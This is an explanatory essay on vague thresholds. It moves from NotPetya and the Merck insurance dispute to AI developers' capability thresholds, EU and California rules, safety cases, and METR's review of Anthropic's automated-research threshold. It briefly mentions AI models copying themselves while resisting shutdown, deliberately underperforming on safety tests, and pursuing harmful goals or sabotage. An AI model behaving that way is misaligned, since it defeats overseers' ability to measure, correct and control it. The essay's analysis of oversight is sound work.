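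Whether the NCSC's finding would hold for a new kind of attack depends on what is new about it. A new tool that exploits an old flaw will fail against a patched computer. A previously unknown flaw has no patch at first, but segmentation can still limit the damage. If the attack arrives inside a trusted update, as NotPetya did, a company that installs updates promptly may be among the first victims. Physical separation can fail too. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

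Backups don't help once someone has published stolen secrets. They may also fail against an attacker who changes a hospital's records slightly every day for a year, because the backups will contain the same errors. Stuxnet similarly deceived operators by showing them normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking. Defenders don't need to define "cyberweapon", but they do need to specify what must keep working and how they would know if it stopped. The NCSC's finding is therefore a good reason to adopt ordinary precautions, but it gives little reason to assume they will be enough against a more capable attacker. AI developers set hacking thresholds for their models partly to get warning of such attackers.

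### What vague wording cost Merck and its insurers

NotPetya also damaged about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck's property insurance covered "all risks", including the destruction of data, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The American and British governments had publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which Russia denied. The insurers argued that a Russian military operation during a conflict with Ukraine was plainly hostile, even though it damaged computers at a company in New Jersey.

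A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge observed that insurers had kept almost the same wording for many years, although they knew that governments were carrying out cyberattacks. Merck could therefore reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack spread through accounting software to civilian companies did not qualify, whoever was responsible. American courts also generally interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear their appeal.

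In the insurance dispute over NotPetya, Merck and its insurers disagreed about what "warlike" covered. Engineers had understood within days how the malware worked, and the courts did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. The insurers had collected premiums that did not allow for a loss they believed they had excluded, and Merck had to sue for money it thought it was owed.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, tried to prevent a repetition. In August 2022 it told its insurers that cyber policies issued or renewed from 31 March 2023 must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Policies also had to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was behind an attack, and to make clear whether they covered computers outside the affected country.

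These requirements are better than "warlike" because they address the questions an insurer would have to answer after an attack like NotPetya, but they still leave room for argument. Nobody has specified how many hospitals or banks must stop working before a country is significantly impaired, and governments may take months to name a culprit or decline to name one. Some of the market's model clauses let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference if no government has assigned blame, so the company that would have to pay helps decide who was responsible.

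Lloyd's had a sound financial reason for the exclusion. Insurers can pay for one burned factory because most of their other customers' factories are still standing, but one program can harm thousands of customers on the same day. The exclusion protects insurers from a loss that could bankrupt them, but customers must then bear that loss themselves or hope their government will help.

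## How do AI developers and laws set thresholds for capabilities they cannot define exactly?

Merck and its insurers argued about a vague phrase after NotPetya had done its damage, but AI developers have to interpret vague phrases before they release a new model, when they decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Most leading developers base this decision on *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of ability at which they have promised to strengthen those safeguards.

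### If-then commitments

The evaluation group METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September, and 11 other companies have since published their own.

In each policy, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the text but could emerge rapidly. A conditional promise does not depend on a forecast, so someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 2080 can both accept it.

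To write a commitment, a developer first names a harm, such as a deliberately started epidemic, and works out what a model would have to do to make it more likely. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The developer then chooses tests for those abilities and attaches safeguards. These may include *classifiers* (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security around the model's *weights* (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

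The tests have to give early warning because a model may improve between assessments. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below the level that matters. If a model reaches an alert threshold but experts judge that it is still far from that level, the company may change the threshold. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also lets the company weaken its own warning system after a model has triggered it.

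OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking an ability closely. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, impossible on that scale with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Abilities that don't meet all five go on a secondary list for further research, which in 2025 included copying oneself while resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. OpenAI therefore makes its weakest commitments on the hazards that are least well defined, since it can hardly attach safeguards to a level that nobody can detect. WHO described a similar problem with neglected virus families, which it compared to keys lost away from the streetlight.

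### One threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Bold marks words that somebody has to interpret.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
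|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "**basic** technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors with "a **basic relevant** technical background" | "**low to medium** resourced actors" |
| How much help | "**significantly** help" | "**meaningful** counterfactual assistance" | "**uplift** in reference scenarios" |
| Result | Weapons with "**serious potential** for **catastrophic** damages" | Known biological or chemical threats | "additional expected harm at **severe** scale" |
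| Compared with | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

These thresholds are worded similarly but could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a biology graduate who tries to make a known pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the tools of 2021, and a 1 in 100 chance with a new model. A tenfold improvement is arguably "significant" help. But 99 out of 100 graduates would still fail, so an assessor at OpenAI could argue that the model does not enable novices to make the pathogen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

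An assessor at Google DeepMind would have to estimate expected harm. If 20 people attempted an attack, and the model raised each person's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01, it would add 20 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.18 successful attacks on average. The expected number of extra deaths would be 18 if a successful attack kills 100 people, and 180,000 if it kills a million. The assessor's conclusion therefore depends on how many people will try and how many would die, and testing the model cannot determine either number.

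The choice of baseline also affects whether developers notice gradual progress. If every new model raised a novice's chance of success by 20 percent over the previous model, no single release would look like a large step, but after five releases the chance would be about 2.5 times what it was (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, reveals this rise. But once a model has reached the threshold, Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If every developer reasons this way, each can justify a release by pointing to the others' models.

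Developers can narrow a vague term by giving examples, without reducing it to a test score. Anthropic has a second threshold for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new kinds of weapons. It explains in footnotes that a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that a "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. Two assessors could still disagree about a particular model, but they would have a similar team in mind.

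Wording can also become looser over time. The research group SaferAI compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework. An early 2025 version mentioned specific abilities, such as helping with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. By September the company had replaced this with "uplift in reference scenarios". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted the change as a loss of precision in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new wording is closer to the feared harm, which Carnap would have counted in its favour, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

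### Counting computation

Legislators can avoid words like "significantly" by using a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training one with 120 billion weights on the same data takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, so that model falls under the presumption, although its answers about viruses would probably not be much better.

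The amount of computation used in training is still a useful first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and cannot lower it by teaching the model to refuse questions. Its main fault is that it does not measure what the model can do. A threshold based on computation covers a large model that learned little of concern and can miss a smaller one that learned from better data. The Arc Institute and its partners used only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Evo 2 on DNA sequences. As a precaution, they left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, although the model's size alone gave them no reason to.

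The proxy also becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. European legislators allowed for such errors by treating the limit as evidence of a dangerous ability rather than a definition of one. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the limit or change the limit itself.

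### Counting deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead defines "catastrophic risk" by the harm a model could contribute to. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law also sets a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only to decide which models it covers.

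A figure for harm makes it fairly easy to say afterwards whether a catastrophe happened. But developers and researchers have chosen very different figures.

| Source | Term | People harmed | Or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | Limit for misuse | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
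| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| MIT's study of 24 risks | Catastrophic | More than a million killed | More than $100 billion |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and expressly declines to adopt any statute's definition. Because it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, it works with two meanings of the term. A reader who moves between the documents could make the same mistake as the official who multiplied probabilities from two definitions of AGI.

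Anthropic had a practical reason for this choice, since a legal definition can change or differ between states. But the term has no single plain meaning to use instead. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity.

A threshold based on the size of a harm can also miss harm spread across many small incidents. If criminals used a model for 1,000 unrelated frauds that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near California's limit. A larger problem is that a developer has to judge the model before any incident has occurred. The law sets an exact number for the harm ("more than 50"), but the phrase "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify whether a chance of one in 100 is enough, or one in a million, so the developer has to use judgment.

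### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic had to apply its biological threshold to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The company had run a trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, compared with 63 percent for those who could also use the model. However, a good written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

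An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. This is a *rule-out assessment*, in which a developer applies stricter safeguards if it is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

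OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer. It had already warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as "High" and turned on the matching safeguards.

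A rule-out assessment produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangerous models. Suppose that 10 of 100 models could help a novice make a weapon. A developer that waits for clear proof might restrict 4 of these 10 and wrongly restrict 1 of the other 90, leaving 6 dangerous models without extra safeguards. A developer that restricts every model it cannot clear might catch all 10 but also restrict 45 harmless ones, so only 18 percent of its restricted models would be dangerous. This trade-off is worthwhile if the safeguards impose little burden and the weapon could kill millions. However, with so many false alarms, the label "cannot rule out" gives other companies and governments little reason to think that a particular model is dangerous.

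These invented figures are optimistic because they leave out the chance that the tests clear a dangerous model. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low. But a developer who tests carelessly will find it easier to rule out an ability, so the method gives protection only if someone checks how hard the developer tried to bring the ability out.

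The safeguards can also be burdensome. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

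OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused some activities and described how development would continue safely. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI must fully halt development when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the Critical level. A developer can therefore use a rule-out assessment to resolve doubt about a model's ability and still be unsure what its own commitment requires.

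### Arguing that a model is safe

A developer can write a *safety case* instead of fixing the tests in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three usual kinds of argument. The developer may claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

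Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical levels. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that people working alone or in small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A biologist could contribute laboratory evidence to such an argument, and a security expert could explain how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. The developer can also explain why a high score on one test does not matter, or why a low score is not reassuring.

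An argument can sound stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the author is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 percent (0.95⁵). The author may also miss a danger nobody thought of, or start from the answer the company wants.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had the last of these faults. One Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared and approved the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. AI developers cannot point to decades of safe use, but they have a stronger commercial reason to finish a safety case quickly.

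A safety case can also wrongly delay a harmless model because its developer cannot yet explain why it is harmless. How well the method works depends mainly on who reviews the case. An independent expert who can demand more tests may be more likely to look for and find the weak claim among the five than a manager who has already announced a release date.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic began with something much closer to a fixed scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its 2023 policy, each with its own list of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them as it learned more.

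The fixed parts of Anthropic's policy caused problems early on. The first version called for a sixfold safety margin in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic said that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. It also replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

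The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic admitted that its preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and developers release stronger models before such trials finish.

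This ambiguity undermined one of the policy's original aims. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its precautionary decisions protected its own models but gave it only a weak case for persuading others.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers went ahead, the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps its ASL-3 protections, publishes a list of safety goals, and issues a report on the risks of its models every three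 to six months.

The ambiguity of the levels is a good reason to replace fixed tests with arguments that draw on more evidence. But the case for making stronger safeguards depend on what competitors do rests on the argument about competition, not on ambiguity, because a company that is unsure where a threshold lies can still promise to stop when it cannot rule out having crossed it. The most controversial result was that Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They added that the old promise was never unconditional. The original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's thresholds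 without equivalent safeguards.

The new thresholds have also changed. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set its threshold for new kinds of weapons at models that could "significantly help" teams with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, the company changed this to models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, in work on weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The harm required is now smaller, but the ability required is more specific and arguably greater. A model could meet either version without meeting the other, so the change did not simply raise or lower the threshold.

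### Who interprets the words?

When a company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides what "significantly" means, it can reach whatever answer suits it. Williams and Freund compare this to a student "grading its own homework". The incentive that makes a developer want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities also gives it a reason to judge itself leniently, and Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

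Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes some of the changes but criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

xAI's conduct in 2025 shows what outsiders can lose when a threshold disappears. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. In July the company released Grok 4, whose test results exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had good reasons to drop the thresholds, but readers could see the problem only because the draft had been specific.

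Developers can reply that a falsely precise threshold would be worse than a vague one. Anthropic's sixfold margin looked rigorous, but nobody could measure it. A company that promised to act when a model scored 80 percent on a certain biology exam might restrict a harmless model that was good at exams and release a dangerous one that scored 79. Staff would also have a reason to keep a model's score just below the published number, as Goodhart's law predicts. With a vague phrase such as "significantly help", assessors can at least focus on the harm and use evidence that did not exist when the company wrote the policy.

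This is a good argument against treating one score as the threshold, but it does little to justify leaving the interpretation to the developer. WHO's rules for declaring an emergency are also vague, but the person who applies them has no commercial interest in the decision. A company could keep its flexible wording and let an independent body decide whether a model meets it. It could also publish in advance what evidence would change its assessment, without promising that one result would be decisive.

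Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic itself has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

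### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI's study, first published in December 2025 and later revised, is the most detailed attempt to measure how much these policies commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

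Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have scored much higher using known methods.

The companies were weakest on the questions a threshold is supposed to settle. No company stated the largest risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Kaplan and Garrick would have wanted a curve of probability against severity rather than a single product of the two, but either would require a probability. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers may get past them. Nearly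 all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists.

These scores rate companies' written policies, not their conduct, so a company that made detailed promises and ignored them would do well. The researchers also credited a framework for having a threshold without judging whether the threshold was sensible. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February rewrite. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

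The scoring is vague too. A framework earned 25 percent on a criterion it "partially addressed" and 50 percent on one it "moderately addressed". The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can identify the exact judgments they dispute. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looks at more than the written frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The generally low scores are therefore more convincing than small differences in rank. They are good evidence that outsiders cannot use the frameworks to predict what a company will do.

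### What the rules require in late 2026

Laws have begun to make the voluntary policies mandatory. Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why the risk is acceptable. The Code also generally calls for independent evaluators. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

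Many of the published frameworks do not meet the Code's standard of "measurable" levels. But the Code lets each developer choose its own levels, so two companies can set quite different thresholds for the same weapon and both comply. The AI Office can question those choices, which gives Europe an outside reviewer that the voluntary policies lack.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. According to Stelling and colleagues, it also remains legally unclear what would count as violating one's own framework. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act when a model gives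 "meaningful" help than a promise that names a test and a score. The law penalises broken promises but doesn't say how specific they must be, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they have no common standard for deciding how much help to someone planning a poisoning is "significant".

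## What happened when an AI developer approached a loosely defined threshold?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, although it was not certain. The next day, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company as a whole had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first was about one model and the second was about the pace of the whole company. By then Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording four times.

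The threshold is for AI that can replace a large team of leading researchers or dramatically speed up the team's work. Anthropic worries about such AI in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now it assesses only AI research, which is easier to test and probably suits AI's current strengths. Faster AI research could also make every other dangerous ability the company monitors arrive sooner.

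### Four changes of wording

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. The split allowed for the possibility that a company could automate its junior jobs without transforming its pace of research. It left open how to tell whether a model could do all of a junior job, since the job changes as researchers hand parts of it to AI.

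In its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. It described the acceleration it had in mind as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This gave assessors a number and a baseline period, but readers noticed that the phrase could mean doubling either the pace at which AI's abilities improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of improvement, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

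It remained unclear whether preventing a slowdown would count. Suppose that progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI's help, but AI kept it at 10. The pace is double what it would have been, but no faster than before. In July, in version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic decided that this would not count. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI and each improvement speeds up the next. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

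The July wording took effect a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report. The change probably did not determine the result, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up at the time rather than holding steady.

### What counts as double?

Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, subject to three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI abilities at twice the rate there would be without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, computation or general productivity, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

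In the policy's worked example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation as the year before and also make their methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

The example implies that research would have to speed up by more than a factor of two. If computation still grows only threefold, efficiency must grow 81 / 3 = 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in methods (3³ = 27). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computation for experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling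 output takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimated the required speed-up at about 4 to 9 times, then raised the estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find.

In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up work on methods by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Overall progress would be only about 21 percent faster, since half of it comes from computation ((1 + 1.41) / 2 ≈ 1.21). The interpretation that Anthropic ruled out in April would therefore have set a much lower threshold. These figures assume that labour and computation matter equally, which nobody has established for AI research.

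The result also depends on the baseline rate that assessors compare current progress with. A gain of 20 points a year on some index is 2.0 times a baseline of 10 points, but only 1.67 times a baseline of 12. Two analysts who agree on every score can therefore disagree about whether progress has doubled. Anthropic requires progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

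The first baseline is ambiguous. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year, extra hiring alone would have raised it to 12, and AI has raised it further to 20. If "the rate we'd expect" means today's rate without AI's help, the baseline is 12 and progress has not doubled. If it means the rate Anthropic would have forecast from its earlier record, the baseline is 10 and progress has doubled. The rest of the test fits the second reading better, because a doubling over today's rate without AI would be due to AI by definition, and Anthropic would not need to ask whether extra staff explained it.

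### From "increasingly difficult" to "met"

The entry-level threshold was still in force on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published such a report for Opus 4.6 without first resolving the uncertainty.

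In its first risk report, published the same month, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in May, accepts that conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

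A more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. By the summer, acceleration without full automation had become the main issue.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had saturated. Its tests of individual tasks were no longer informative, so the company had to rely more on estimates of its overall pace.

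Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that the private figures for one indicator implied 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

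METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR regards as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which it could not have done while it considered it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. Under the present policy, Anthropic treats the threshold as met only once it determines that one of the two conditions holds, so in August it treated the threshold as not met despite this doubt.

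Anthropic revised its account again as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, citing its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of its current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

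Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations in the test, because benchmark scores are a lagging indicator. They improve only after the research that produced a better model is over, so a company that waits for several models to confirm a faster trend may make its safety decisions too late. But if-then commitments appealed to people with different forecasts because the trigger was something a model could do. In Anthropic's test, the trigger can itself be a forecast, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

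### What METR found

METR had unusually good access to evidence about Anthropic's pace. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR had scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

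METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared between the second and third filings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

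One part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that, since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

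The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger.

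Adding recent internal models moved the estimate the other way, raising it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. The internal models made that explanation less convincing. An outsider with only public scores could therefore miss the threshold being crossed.

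It is also hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details confidential. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

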